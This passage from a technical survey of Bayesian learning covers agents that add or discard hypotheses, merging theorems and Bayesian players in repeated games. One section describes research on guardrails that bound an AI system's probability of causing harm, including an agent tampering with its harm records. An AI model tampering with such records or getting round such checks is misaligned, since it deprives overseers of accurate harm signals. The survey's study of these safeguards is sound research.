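Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a "forward-looking" agent in two versions. The preliminary one modifies the silent rule by limiting newcomers' posterior weights. The agent starts with a reserve d, which may be larger than 1, and subtracts each newcomer's posterior weight from it. No newcomer may receive more than a fixed c < 1. The reserve excludes the stream of newcomers with a weight of 0.11 each, since a reserve of 1 covers only nine of them.

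The final version keeps the hybrid rule and its catch-all but changes how the agent treats old data. When the agent adds a new hypothesis, it ignores the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the past data x and uses P(x), the product of the agent's own predictions, instead. The hypothesis therefore starts with the same predictive record as the agent, and only later data can raise or lower its weight. Sterkenburg and de Heide took this method from research on prediction with expert advice, where Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk used it for experts who sometimes abstain.

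With this change, a new hypothesis starts with a posterior weight equal to its share of the list's total prior, counting itself, which is p / (1 − τ + p). In the fair-coin example, the five new hypotheses start with weights of 1/3, 1/7, 1/15, 1/31 and 1/63, compared with about 0.9 or more under the hybrid rule. The error each one causes when it is added falls from 0.13 for the first to 0.006 for the fifth.

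Sterkenburg and de Heide prefer the final version. They regard the reserve of posterior weight mainly as a technical device because, unlike the catch-all, it has no natural interpretation.

### Why the repairs work

The proof that both versions converge extends the argument for an ordinary mixture. Suppose the true hypothesis μ joins the list with posterior weight w. Afterwards, each observation multiplies its weight by the ratio of μ's probability for that observation to the agent's. Each newcomer that enters with posterior weight pⱼ multiplies it by 1 − pⱼ. After further observations y and n newcomers, the weight of μ is therefore

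w · (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₙ) · μ(y) / P(y),

where μ(y) and P(y) are conditional on the data from before μ arrived. Since a weight can't exceed 1,

P(y) ≥ w · (1 − p₁) · … · (1 − pₙ) · μ(y).

This inequality gives dominance as long as the product of the factors 1 − pⱼ stays above some positive number b. Sterkenburg and de Heide derive the same inequality by induction over the arrivals, then find a value of b for each version.

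For the version with a posterior reserve, b = e^(−d/(1 − c)). With a reserve of d = 1 and a maximum of c = 1/2 per newcomer, b is about 0.14, which adds at most 2 nats to the excess log loss.

For the version with a catch-all, each factor 1 − pⱼ is the list's total prior before the arrival divided by its total after it. In the fair-coin example, the list's total grows from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8, so the first two factors are 2/3 and 6/7. When we multiply the factors, the intermediate totals cancel, leaving the list's total when μ joined divided by its latest total. The latest total is at most 1, so the product never falls below the list's total when μ joined, which gives b = 1/2 in the example.

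The hybrid rule without the repair has no such b. Its first three factors are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.06, and the product quickly tends to 0 as more factors are included.

In the version with a catch-all, the true hypothesis arrives with a weight w equal to its prior divided by the list's total, so the w · b in the bound is the prior that the agent took from the catch-all for it. If someone proposes the truth after a thousand tosses and the agent gives it a prior of 0.01, the agent's excess log loss from then on is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, no matter how many false hypotheses follow. An ordinary agent with a prior of 0.01 on the truth from the start has the same bound.

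Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then implies that the completed agent measure merges strongly with the truth. The completed measure gives the same next-symbol probabilities as the agent, so the agent merges weakly with the truth.

### Should old data count for a new theory?

The final version achieves this by ignoring how well a new hypothesis fits the old data, which many philosophers would find hard to accept. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that well-known data have often supported new theories. A standard example is Einstein's 1915 explanation of an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Statisticians also count old data when they judge a new model. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes what Dennis Lindley called "extending the conversation", in which a researcher adds a new model and calculates its posterior from all the data so far.

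Wenmackers and Romeijn designed their framework to account for such cases. Once their inspector thinks of the possibility that the strips are contaminated, she takes the five positive tests as strong evidence for this new hypothesis, without ordering more dishes. Wenmackers and Romeijn find this reasonable.

The forward-looking inspector would have to keep ordering dishes. With the same priors as before, the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated enters with a weight of about 0.02. Each further positive test multiplies its odds against the careless-kitchen hypothesis by five, so its weight is about 0.71 after three more positive tests and above 0.99 after six. She reaches the right conclusion but pays for six dishes that she arguably didn't need.

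Others defend ignoring old data, arguing that using them counts the same evidence twice. The inspector thought of contaminated strips because all the tests were positive, and her prior for that hypothesis may already reflect those results. Fit to old data also can't separate good new hypotheses from bad ones. The contamination hypothesis gives the five positive tests a probability of 1, but so does any hypothesis tailored to the results.

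We could try to separate them by their priors. Under Solomonoff's weights, a hypothesis that reproduces thirty random tosses usually needs a program about thirty bits longer, which lowers its prior enough to cancel its advantage on the data. "Every test is positive" needs only a short program. If people could assign priors this way, old data would be much less dangerous. But no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every hypothesis, and someone who has just thought of a theory will find it hard to judge how much of the data went into it.

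The version with a posterior reserve is a compromise, although Sterkenburg and de Heide don't present it as one. The agent may choose a newcomer's posterior weight for any reason, including its fit to old data, as long as the weight stays within the reserve and the maximum. By the inequality above, a newcomer with posterior weight p weakens the guarantee for every older hypothesis by ln(1/(1 − p)). If the inspector gives contaminated strips a weight of 0.992 at once, the guarantee weakens by at most 4.8 nats. She can make a few such judgements but, unlike the agent in the fair-coin example, she can't keep making them forever.

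### What remains open

Sterkenburg and de Heide prove only weak merging, which concerns the next observation. They conjecture that the forward-looking agent also merges strongly, but the question still appears to be open.

The agent's beliefs about the distant future leave out hypotheses that it will adopt later. The completed agent measure includes the influence of those hypotheses, so it can differ from the agent's current beliefs about any event more than one step ahead. For a single distribution, convergence one step ahead implies convergence any fixed number of steps ahead. But the open-minded agent's successive beliefs need not come from a single distribution, so even its forecasts two steps ahead are not guaranteed to converge.

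As the agent uses up its reserve, the hypotheses it adds have less influence, and the two sets of beliefs should converge. On some sequences, however, part of the reserve may never be used. Hypotheses that the agent would add only if it saw different data could then keep its long-range beliefs from converging with the completed agent measure. Sterkenburg and de Heide expect such cases to have probability 0.

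The proof also relies on each new hypothesis reducing all the old weights by the same factor. If adding a hypothesis could shift weight from one old hypothesis to another, the true hypothesis might lose more weight than the inequality allows. Economists and philosophers study this assumption under the name "reverse Bayesianism". *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) credits it to Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø and to Takashi Hayashi, and applies it to an agent that samples objects of a kind it has never encountered.

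Anna Mahtani published counterexamples to the assumption in 2021. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from them that we need a theory of how an agent revises its set of possibilities before we can say how it should extend its probabilities to the new ones. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate new possibilities without amendment, and rejects the common argument that it would need a defective catch-all to do so. These disputes are about whether a rational agent should follow the rule of equal reduction. They don't affect the theorems, which assume that the agent follows it.

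The theorems also don't cover when an agent should look for new hypotheses. In *Bayesian learning*, de Heide (2021) names this question as a direction for future research. Scientists usually start looking when the data fit their current hypotheses badly, as the inspector did. An agent could test its list in the same way and add new hypotheses only when the list fails the test. If the test has a fixed rate of false alarms, the agent will typically keep adding false hypotheses forever, even with the true one on the list. If the test becomes stricter over time, so that the probabilities of a false alarm have a finite sum, then with probability 1 the agent adds only finitely many hypotheses after the true one. The agent then merges strongly, even if it lets old data count in full. But a stricter test also takes longer to detect that the true hypothesis is missing.

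## An agent that discards unlikely hypotheses

An agent that keeps adding hypotheses will eventually have more than it can handle, so it might drop those that the data have made improbable. But misleading data could make it drop the true hypothesis as well. The agent can keep this risk small, because the true hypothesis is unlikely ever to lose most of its initial weight.

An agent has two reasons to drop unlikely hypotheses. The first is to save computation, since it has to update every hypothesis's weight after every observation. The second is to make caution practical. A cautious agent can plan for the worst case among its hypotheses, but on a long list some far-fetched hypothesis will predict disaster whatever the agent does, so the agent needs a rule for which hypotheses to consider.

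The agent deletes hypotheses permanently to save computation. To be more cautious, it can instead keep the weights of all its hypotheses and draw up a new short list after each observation, so that a hypothesis dropped from the list can return.

### How far the truth's weight can fall

Let the true hypothesis μ have prior weight w. Its posterior weight after the data x is w · μ(x) / ξ(x), which is at most δ times its prior exactly when

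μ(x) ≤ δ · ξ(x).

Let S be the set of finite sequences at which the truth's posterior weight first falls below δ times its prior. No sequence in S is the beginning of another, so at most one can occur, and the mixture's probabilities for them sum to at most 1. The true probability of each is at most δ times the mixture's, so the true probabilities sum to at most δ. The probability that the truth's posterior weight ever falls this low is therefore at most δ.

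This result covers the whole infinite future and assumes only a grain of truth. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive it from the fact that the expected value of the inverse of the truth's weight never rises under the true probabilities. They compare this inverse to the price of a stock. If the price had a probability above δ of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, an investor could expect to profit by buying the stock and selling it if that happened, which is impossible when the price never rises on average.

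The bound is nearly exact in some cases. Suppose the truth is a fair coin with a prior weight of 0.01, and the only rival hypothesis is "every toss gives a 1". After ten 1s in a row, the fair coin's weight is 0.0000099, just under a thousandth of its prior. A fair coin gives ten 1s in a row with probability 1/1,024, which is close to the bound of 1/1,000.

Here the first 0 restores the fair coin's weight, but the loss can also be permanent. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the first observation is a 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under a false one. Both hypotheses treat every later observation as a fair coin flip, so only the first observation changes their weights. If it is a 1, the true hypothesis's weight drops to about δ times its prior (when that prior is small) and stays there.

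### Deleting hypotheses permanently

Suppose the agent deletes every hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below 0.00001 and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.01, the threshold is a thousandth of that prior, so the probability that the agent ever deletes the true hypothesis is at most 0.001. Deleting false hypotheses doesn't increase this risk, because it can only raise the true hypothesis's weight.

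Deleting hypotheses doesn't weaken the guarantee on log loss as long as the agent keeps the true one. In the previous section, adding a hypothesis with weight p multiplied the true hypothesis's weight by 1 − p. Deleting false hypotheses with a total weight of d divides the true hypothesis's weight by 1 − d, which raises it. The agent's excess log loss therefore stays below the usual limit of ln(1/w), and each deletion lowers the limit slightly.

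The agent also merges strongly with the truth if it keeps the true hypothesis. Only finitely many hypotheses start above the threshold, so the agent can end up with only finitely many different lists of hypotheses. The mixture over each list that contains the truth merges strongly with probability 1, so the agent does too, whichever of these lists it ends up with.

If the agent does discard the true hypothesis, it can't recover. In the fair-coin example, it deletes the fair coin after ten 1s and becomes certain that every toss will give a 1. The next 0 contradicts its only remaining hypothesis, so Bayes's rule would require dividing by zero.

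The main drawback of a fixed threshold is that it leaves the agent with a short list of hypotheses. At most 100,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.00001 or more, so the agent deletes almost all of an infinite list before seeing any data, including the truth if its prior is below the threshold. Under Solomonoff's weights, the agent would immediately delete every hypothesis whose shortest program has 17 bits or more. Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten reduces the risk of deleting the truth by the same factor for any given prior and allows ten times as many hypotheses, but the list is still finite.

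The agent could instead delete each hypothesis when its weight falls below a thousandth of its own prior. The risk of deleting the true hypothesis would then be at most 0.001, however small its prior. But the agent would have to start with the whole infinite list of hypotheses, which defeats the purpose of saving computation.

If the true hypothesis is not among those the agent considers, deletion can make a temporary error permanent. Suppose the agent considers only a 1/3-coin and a 2/3-coin while watching a fair coin. Without deletion, it keeps swinging between them. If it deletes any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below 0.00001, it deletes one of the two as soon as either symbol has appeared 17 more times than the other, which takes 289 tosses on average. From then on, it assigns the same probability to a 1 on every toss, either 1/3 or 2/3.

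### The smallest list with a given share of the weight

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a cautious agent that plans using only its most probable hypotheses. After each observation, the agent ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and adds them to a list in that order until their total weight exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the listed hypotheses.

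Cohen and Hutter prove that all the hypotheses on the short list merge strongly with the truth, even though the list can keep changing. The theorem requires only that the full list be finite or countable and contain the truth.

The proof relies on Hutter's earlier result that each hypothesis either merges with the truth or loses all its weight in the limit. Cohen and Hutter add that the limits of the weights sum to 1, so no share of the weight keeps moving down the list forever. A finite set of hypotheses, all of which merge with the truth, therefore ends up with nearly all the weight. Eventually the short list contains only members of this set.

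The short list may leave out the true hypothesis. In the first section's example, where two hypotheses differ only on the first toss, the true one can end up with a weight of 3/7. With β = 0.5, the short list then contains only the false one. This does no harm because both hypotheses make the same predictions for all later tosses.

For safety, the short list may also need to include a particular false hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter consider an event E that has never happened, such as a catastrophe, and a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E, the data can't distinguish this hypothesis from the truth, so its weight stays a fixed fraction c of the truth's weight. If its weight stays above 1 − β, it must be on the short list, because the other hypotheses together hold less than β. The worst-case reward for causing E is then 0, so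 the agent either does something else or asks a mentor to choose.

By the bound on the truth's weight, this caution lasts forever with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

For example, if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. The designers have to give the agent a list of hypotheses that contains the truth and the corresponding pessimistic hypothesis, but they don't have to describe E to it. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the list contains both by including every hypothesis that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory. They also assume that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The mentor can still cause E, so the guarantee only helps if the mentor is safe. If the agent's hypotheses about the mentor also include the true one, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that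 it asks for help tends to 0.

Keeping a short list doesn't save much computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that examines hypotheses in decreasing order of prior and stops when no unexamined hypothesis could belong on the list. The product w · H(x) can't exceed the prior w, so the algorithm can ignore hypotheses with very low priors. But a fair coin gives any sequence of 100 tosses a probability of only 2^(−100). To be sure that no other hypothesis has a higher product on such data, the agent has to examine hypotheses with priors almost that low. Under Solomonoff's weights, these include all programs of up to roughly 100 bits.

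### A relative threshold for imitation

The list of hypotheses that hold a share β of the weight can be very long. If a million hypotheses have equal weights, a share of 0.9 requires more than 900,000 of them. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) limit the list's length by ranking the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of it and all those ranked above it.

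With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and α = 0.1, the agent keeps only the first two hypotheses. The third fails because 0.08 is less than a tenth of 0.98, the total weight of the first three. The list has at most 1/α members, since the nth hypothesis can have at most 1/n of the total weight of the first n. It always includes every hypothesis with a weight of at least α, so the true hypothesis stays on the list at all times with probability at least 1 − α/w.

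In Cohen and colleagues' setting, the agent imitates a demonstrator, and each hypothesis gives the probabilities of the demonstrator's actions. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any listed hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one hypothesis gives "left" and "right" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives each 0.5. The agent then goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. As long as the truth is on the list, the agent is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be.

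Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. The agent may ask infinitely often, but the probability of asking tends to 0. The theorem makes no assumptions about the environment, which never has to restart. It does assume that the demonstrator's true strategy is on a countable list.

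The bound is loose. In a test with about half a million hypotheses, the agent took over from a travel agent who picks restaurants for three demanding clients. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, it asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, while the theorem's limit for this case is above 10⁵⁰. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Choosing α is also difficult. It has to be well below w to keep the true hypothesis on the list, but nobody knows w without knowing which hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w, but they suggest that the agent first watch the demonstrator for a while and use the resulting posterior as its new prior. This should raise the true hypothesis's weight unless most of the hypotheses behave alike during that time.

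### Limiting the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues use the same relative threshold to check actions before an AI system takes them. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. If α is below δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any listed hypothesis.

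A guardrail can therefore block any action for which the right side exceeds an acceptable level. The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on a countable list and has positive prior weight, but the observations may depend on the past in any way.

A simpler bound doesn't require constructing the list. It is the largest product of any hypothesis's posterior weight and its probability of harm, divided by δ · w. This bound is usually too weak to be useful. If δ and w are both 0.01, for example, a hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.001 makes the bound at least 5, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

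There is a third option when observations are independent and no two hypotheses are identical. The agent finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. From some point on, that hypothesis's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, but the theorem doesn't establish when that point comes.

Taking the maximum also helps when the data can't separate two hypotheses about harm. Suppose under one hypothesis the harm signal shows whether harm has occurred, while under the other it shows only whether someone recorded harm. The two agree until the recording fails, so earlier data can't favour the correct one. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the list until then. An agent that counts tampering with the records as harm could therefore avoid the first instance of tampering.

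Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game where an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with uncertain rewards. The agent seeks high rewards, but any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. There are 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses about how the rewards depend on the actions' features.

With α near 0, the guardrail based on the relative threshold blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's average probability of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

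The theorem gives a guarantee here only if α is below 1/1,024, the prior probability of the true hypothesis. For larger values of α, the highest listed probability of harm still exceeded the true probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When α was large and the true probability of harm was 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

Excessive caution remains an open problem. Even after a lot of data, some simple hypothesis may fit all of it and still predict that a harmless action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe actions.

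### Keeping only the most probable hypothesis

The shortest possible list contains only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Many practical learning methods do roughly this when they fit a single model with a penalty for complexity and use it for all predictions. Hutter (2009) proved in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that, for any countable list containing the truth, the currently most probable hypothesis merges strongly with the truth.

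However, the errors along the way can be much larger than the full mixture's. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) shows that the expected sum of squared errors, counting both symbols, is at most 21/w, where w is the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The limit for the full mixture is ln(1/w). For w = 0.01, these limits are 2,100 and 4.6. Cohen and colleagues later proved a limit of 6/w + 3, or 603 in this case, for an agent that averages over its n most probable hypotheses, for any n.

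An example from Poland and Hutter shows that errors of order 1/w do occur. Suppose the true sequence is all 1s, and there are 99 false hypotheses. The first predicts 0s from the start, the second predicts a single 1 and then 0s, the third predicts two 1s and then 0s, and so on. Each of the 100 hypotheses, including the true one, has a prior weight of 0.01.

Each observation refutes exactly one false hypothesis, and the others remain tied. Poland and Hutter analyse an agent that finds the best hypothesis for each possible next symbol and compares the two. This agent gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 for 99 steps. An agent that follows a single leading hypothesis does even worse if it breaks ties in favour of the hypothesis that is about to fail, because it then predicts a 0 with certainty and is wrong 99 times in a row.

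The full mixture guesses wrong at most once, because the hypothesis about to fail has only a small share of the weight until very few hypotheses are left. *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) studies a third method that draws a hypothesis at random at each step, with probability proportional to its posterior weight. In this example, that method guesses wrong about 4.2 times on average. With a suitable prior, Poland's general limit for random draws is also far below 1/w.

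Even when every hypothesis is a coin, the total error can be of order 1/w. Suppose the true coin is fair and the false hypotheses have biases 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With 1,000 such coins and equal priors, Poland and Hutter's result implies that if the agent predicts with only the most probable hypothesis, the squared errors in its probability of a 1 sum to at least 11.8 on average. For the full mixture, that sum is at most about 3.5. Poland and Hutter consider this case tolerable in practice, because the errors soon become small and add up to a large total only over an extremely long time.

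## Bayesian players who must predict each other

When two Bayesian agents play each other, each has to predict a strategy that is a best response to the opponent's beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem shows that if both have a grain of truth, they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Two later impossibility results show why this condition is hard to meet.

### The repeated game

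Two players repeat the same game forever. In each round, both choose an action at the same time, see what the other chose, and receive payoffs that depend on the pair of actions. A player values the payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, … at

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with γ = 0 cares only about the current round.

Neither player knows the other's strategy, so each spreads his prior weight over a class of possible strategies. Each strategy, together with the rules of the game, gives him a hypothesis about his subjective environment, which assigns probabilities to what he will observe after each of his actions. The mixture of these strategies is formally a strategy too, because it gives a probability for each of the opponent's actions after each history. *Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on such models, explains that a player who is certain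 of this averaged strategy expects the same course of play as one who spreads his belief over the class.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected discounted payoff under the player's beliefs. It has to account for everything the player might learn during the game, so it is often more complicated than any strategy he considers possible for his opponent. This makes the grain of truth problem hard, because a class that both players use has to contain a best response to a mixture over its own strategies.

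### Grim-trigger strategies

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a small class that does this. Suppose that the payoffs in each round are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let gₜ be the strategy that cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever, but switches to permanent defection earlier if either player defects. The class contains gₜ for t = 0, 1, 2, … and g∞, which never defects first. Wyeth and colleagues trace this example to Kalai and Lehrer.

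Whatever prior a player has over this class, some gₜ is a best response. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so he should do the same. Until then, the only possible history of each length is unbroken cooperation, so he only has to decide in which round to defect first, if ever.

For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the player thinks his opponent uses g₁₀ with probability w and g∞ otherwise. If he defects in round 10, he gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 13 from round 10 onward. If he cooperates until his opponent defects, he gets 30 against g∞ and 11.1 against g₁₀. Cooperating is better if w is below about 0.90. Otherwise he defects in round 10, one round before he expects his opponent to. His best response is therefore either g∞ or g₉, and both are in the class.

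If both players give positive weight to every gₜ and choose best responses from the class, both have a grain of truth. As Leike and colleagues note, they then either both cooperate forever or both defect from some round on.

### Adding tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the class breaks the grain of truth property.

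For example, suppose the player now gives g₁₀ a weight of 0.8 and tit-for-tat a weight of 0.2. Both cooperate with a cooperator for the first ten rounds, so a player who cooperates can't tell them apart during those rounds. The table gives the discounted payoffs from round 10 on, again with γ = 0.9.

| Player's strategy | Against g₁₀ | Against tit-for-tat | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect from round 10 on (g₉) | 13 | 13 | 13 |
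| Defect from round 11 on (g₁₀) | 12 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Cooperate until the opponent defects (g∞) | 11.1 | 30 | 14.9 |
| Defect in round 11, then cooperate again if the opponent cooperated in that round | 12 | 28.5 | 15.3 |

The last strategy does best. Defecting in round 11 protects the player against g₁₀ and reveals which opponent he faces. If the opponent is tit-for-tat, he accepts one round of retaliation, and then cooperation resumes.

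No strategy in the class behaves like this, since each gₜ defects forever after its first defection and tit-for-tat never defects first. Tit-for-tat earns the same as g∞ here, and the remaining gₜ earn less than the best one in the table. The player can also give tiny weights to all the other strategies without changing the order, so some priors that put positive weight on every strategy in the class have a best response outside it.

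We could add the probing strategy to the class, but then the opponent might also probe, which can change the best response again. Leike and colleagues consider this problem typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't depend on a particular class. It applies to any number of players who discount the future and play best responses to their beliefs, under four conditions:

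1. Each player knows his own payoffs. He needn't know anyone else's.
2. Everyone sees all the actions after each round.
3. Each player believes that his opponents choose their strategies independently of one another. (This matters only with three or more players.)
4. The true distribution over infinite courses of play is absolutely continuous with respect to each player's beliefs, given his own strategy. A grain of truth is enough for this.

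Then, with probability 1, for every ε > 0 there is a round after which the probabilities of all future events are within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The proof starts with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, by which each player's beliefs about future play merge strongly with the truth.

A best response to a player's prior remains a best response to his posterior after any history he thought possible. If he could gain by changing his strategy at that point, he could have planned the change from the beginning and expected a higher payoff. So each player eventually responds optimally to forecasts that are almost correct.

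This isn't yet an equilibrium, because the forecasts are only correct about what actually happens. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperate, whatever the other does, and each is certain that the other uses g∞. Each is playing a best response to his beliefs, and each predicts the other perfectly. But both are wrong about what would happen if they defected. A player who defected forever against this opponent would earn 40 instead of 30, so the two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. (Neither player has a grain of truth about the other's strategy here. Absolute continuity still holds, because both give endless cooperation probability 1.)

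The last step removes these errors by changing the strategies only after deviations that never occur. In the example, we replace "always cooperate" with g∞ for both players. Each would now respond to a defection as the other expects, and play proceeds as before. In general, the new strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, since each player's beliefs about the results of deviating are now almost correct too.

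The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach. *Belief Learning* stresses that it is an equilibrium of the repeated game, which usually has very many equilibria if the players are patient. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating forever and defecting forever can both be equilibrium outcomes.

### Three strategies for matching pennies

The theorem assumes that the players' beliefs are compatible with what they do. Natural beliefs violate this assumption in matching pennies, a game in which each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from his opponent if both show the same side and loses 1 otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2 in every round.

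Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, supposes that each player considers three strategies possible for the other: tossing a fair coin every round, always showing heads, and always showing tails. A player who gives each strategy positive weight will learn to predict an opponent who uses any of them.

But none of the three is a best response to these beliefs. One best response for the matcher is to choose a side for the first round and then always show the side his opponent showed first. The mismatcher can likewise choose a side for the first round and then always show the opposite of what the matcher showed first.

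Suppose both play this way and both show heads in round 1. From round 2 on, the matcher shows heads and the mismatcher shows tails. After round 2, the matcher has seen a head followed by a tail, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Every action is equally good against a fair coin, so he can keep showing heads. He then loses every round while still giving the next tail a probability of only 1/2. In the other starting positions too, the winner of the first round loses all the others.

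The equilibrium strategy is on the list, but an optimizing player won't use it while he thinks his opponent might always show heads or always show tails, because he would give up the chance to exploit such an opponent. For both players to toss fair coins, each must be certain from the start that the other does too, so they must already be in equilibrium before the first round.

Letting the players consider more possible biases doesn't solve the problem. If each player spreads his belief evenly over all fixed probabilities of heads, he predicts by Laplace's rule. He then shows heads or tails with certainty in every round, unless his forecast is exactly 1/2. So neither player behaves like a coin with a fixed bias, although each is certain that the other does. Nachbar compares this to two players who are each sure they are the cleverer one.

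### Nachbar's theorem

Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that these failures are typical. Suppose each player has a set of strategies that his opponent takes seriously. For many games, no beliefs allow the two sets to meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability.** If the players use any two strategies from the sets, each player's forecasts become accurate, except perhaps in a vanishing share of rounds.
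- **Closure under simple changes.** For every deterministic strategy in one player's set, the other's set contains each variant that follows the same pattern with relabelled actions, such as one that shows tails whenever the original shows heads.
- **Deterministic counterparts.** For every randomizing strategy, the same set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the original gives a probability above some fixed ξ > 0.
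- **Near-best responses.** For every ε > 0, each player's set contains a strategy that comes within ε of the highest expected payoff after every history that he considers possible.

Nachbar treats the second and third conditions as a single requirement of diversity. Sets of strategies defined by a common limit on complexity meet this requirement, such as all strategies that remember only the last k rounds or all strategies that a program can carry out. He calls the fourth condition consistency.

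The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic matcher strategy s is the mismatcher's strategy that always shows the opposite of what s shows. The mismatcher can play it because both players see the whole history, so he can work out what s will do next. By closure, the twin is in his set.

If the two strategies meet, the matcher loses 1 in every round. By learnability, he comes to expect to keep losing 1 per round while he follows s. But he could expect 0 per round by tossing a coin, so s is far from a best response. Since s could be any deterministic strategy in the matcher's set, none of them is close to a best response.

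Randomizing doesn't avoid this. If a random strategy came within ε of the best payoff, its deterministic counterpart would come within ε/((1 − γ)ξ). Otherwise, the random strategy would lose too much when it took the same actions as its counterpart. For small enough ε, this bound contradicts the result for deterministic strategies.

The theorem covers matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games at any level of patience. If the players are impatient enough, it also covers every other game in which neither player has an action at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always better within a single round. The grim-trigger class therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and the failure with tit-for-tat has a different cause.

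Enlarging the sets doesn't help either. If both players consider all strategies with a memory of k rounds, a best response needs a longer memory. If they consider all strategies that a program can carry out, no program can carry out a best response. The set of all strategies contains the best responses, but no player can learn to predict every strategy in it, whatever their beliefs. The construction that produces, for any predictor, a sequence it fails to predict also applies to strategies.

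Nachbar connects his result to the statistician Philip Dawid's 1985 observation that a forecaster whose hypotheses are closed under simple changes produces forecasts that form a process more complicated than any of those hypotheses. In a game, the opponent may be forecasting too, so each player can behave in a way that the other has ruled out. Players who are sure to learn and whose sets of hypotheses contain their best responses must therefore have excluded some simple variants from the start. Nachbar regards this as building part of the equilibrium into their beliefs.

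### Players who are unsure of each other's payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) assume that each player is slightly unsure how much the other values winning. They put no other conditions on the players' beliefs, and the players needn't even be Bayesian.

In their example, A and B play matching pennies for prizes. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke. If A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

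Suppose first that both players predict well and care only about the current round. If A is certain to show heads, B foresees this with near certainty and shows tails. A foresees that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Any other definite choice leads to the same kind of contradiction, so at least one of them must randomize.

A rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If B forecasts that A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's valuations u have to satisfy

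0.127 · u(buy a cone) + 0.873 · u(get chips) = 0.127 · u(get a coke) + 0.873 · u(buy a shake).

The left side is the value of showing heads and the right side is the value of showing tails. B's forecast depends only on her beliefs and the history so far, and there are finitely many possible histories of each length. If her tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that they make the two sides equal for any of these forecasts is zero. Rational players therefore almost never randomize, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

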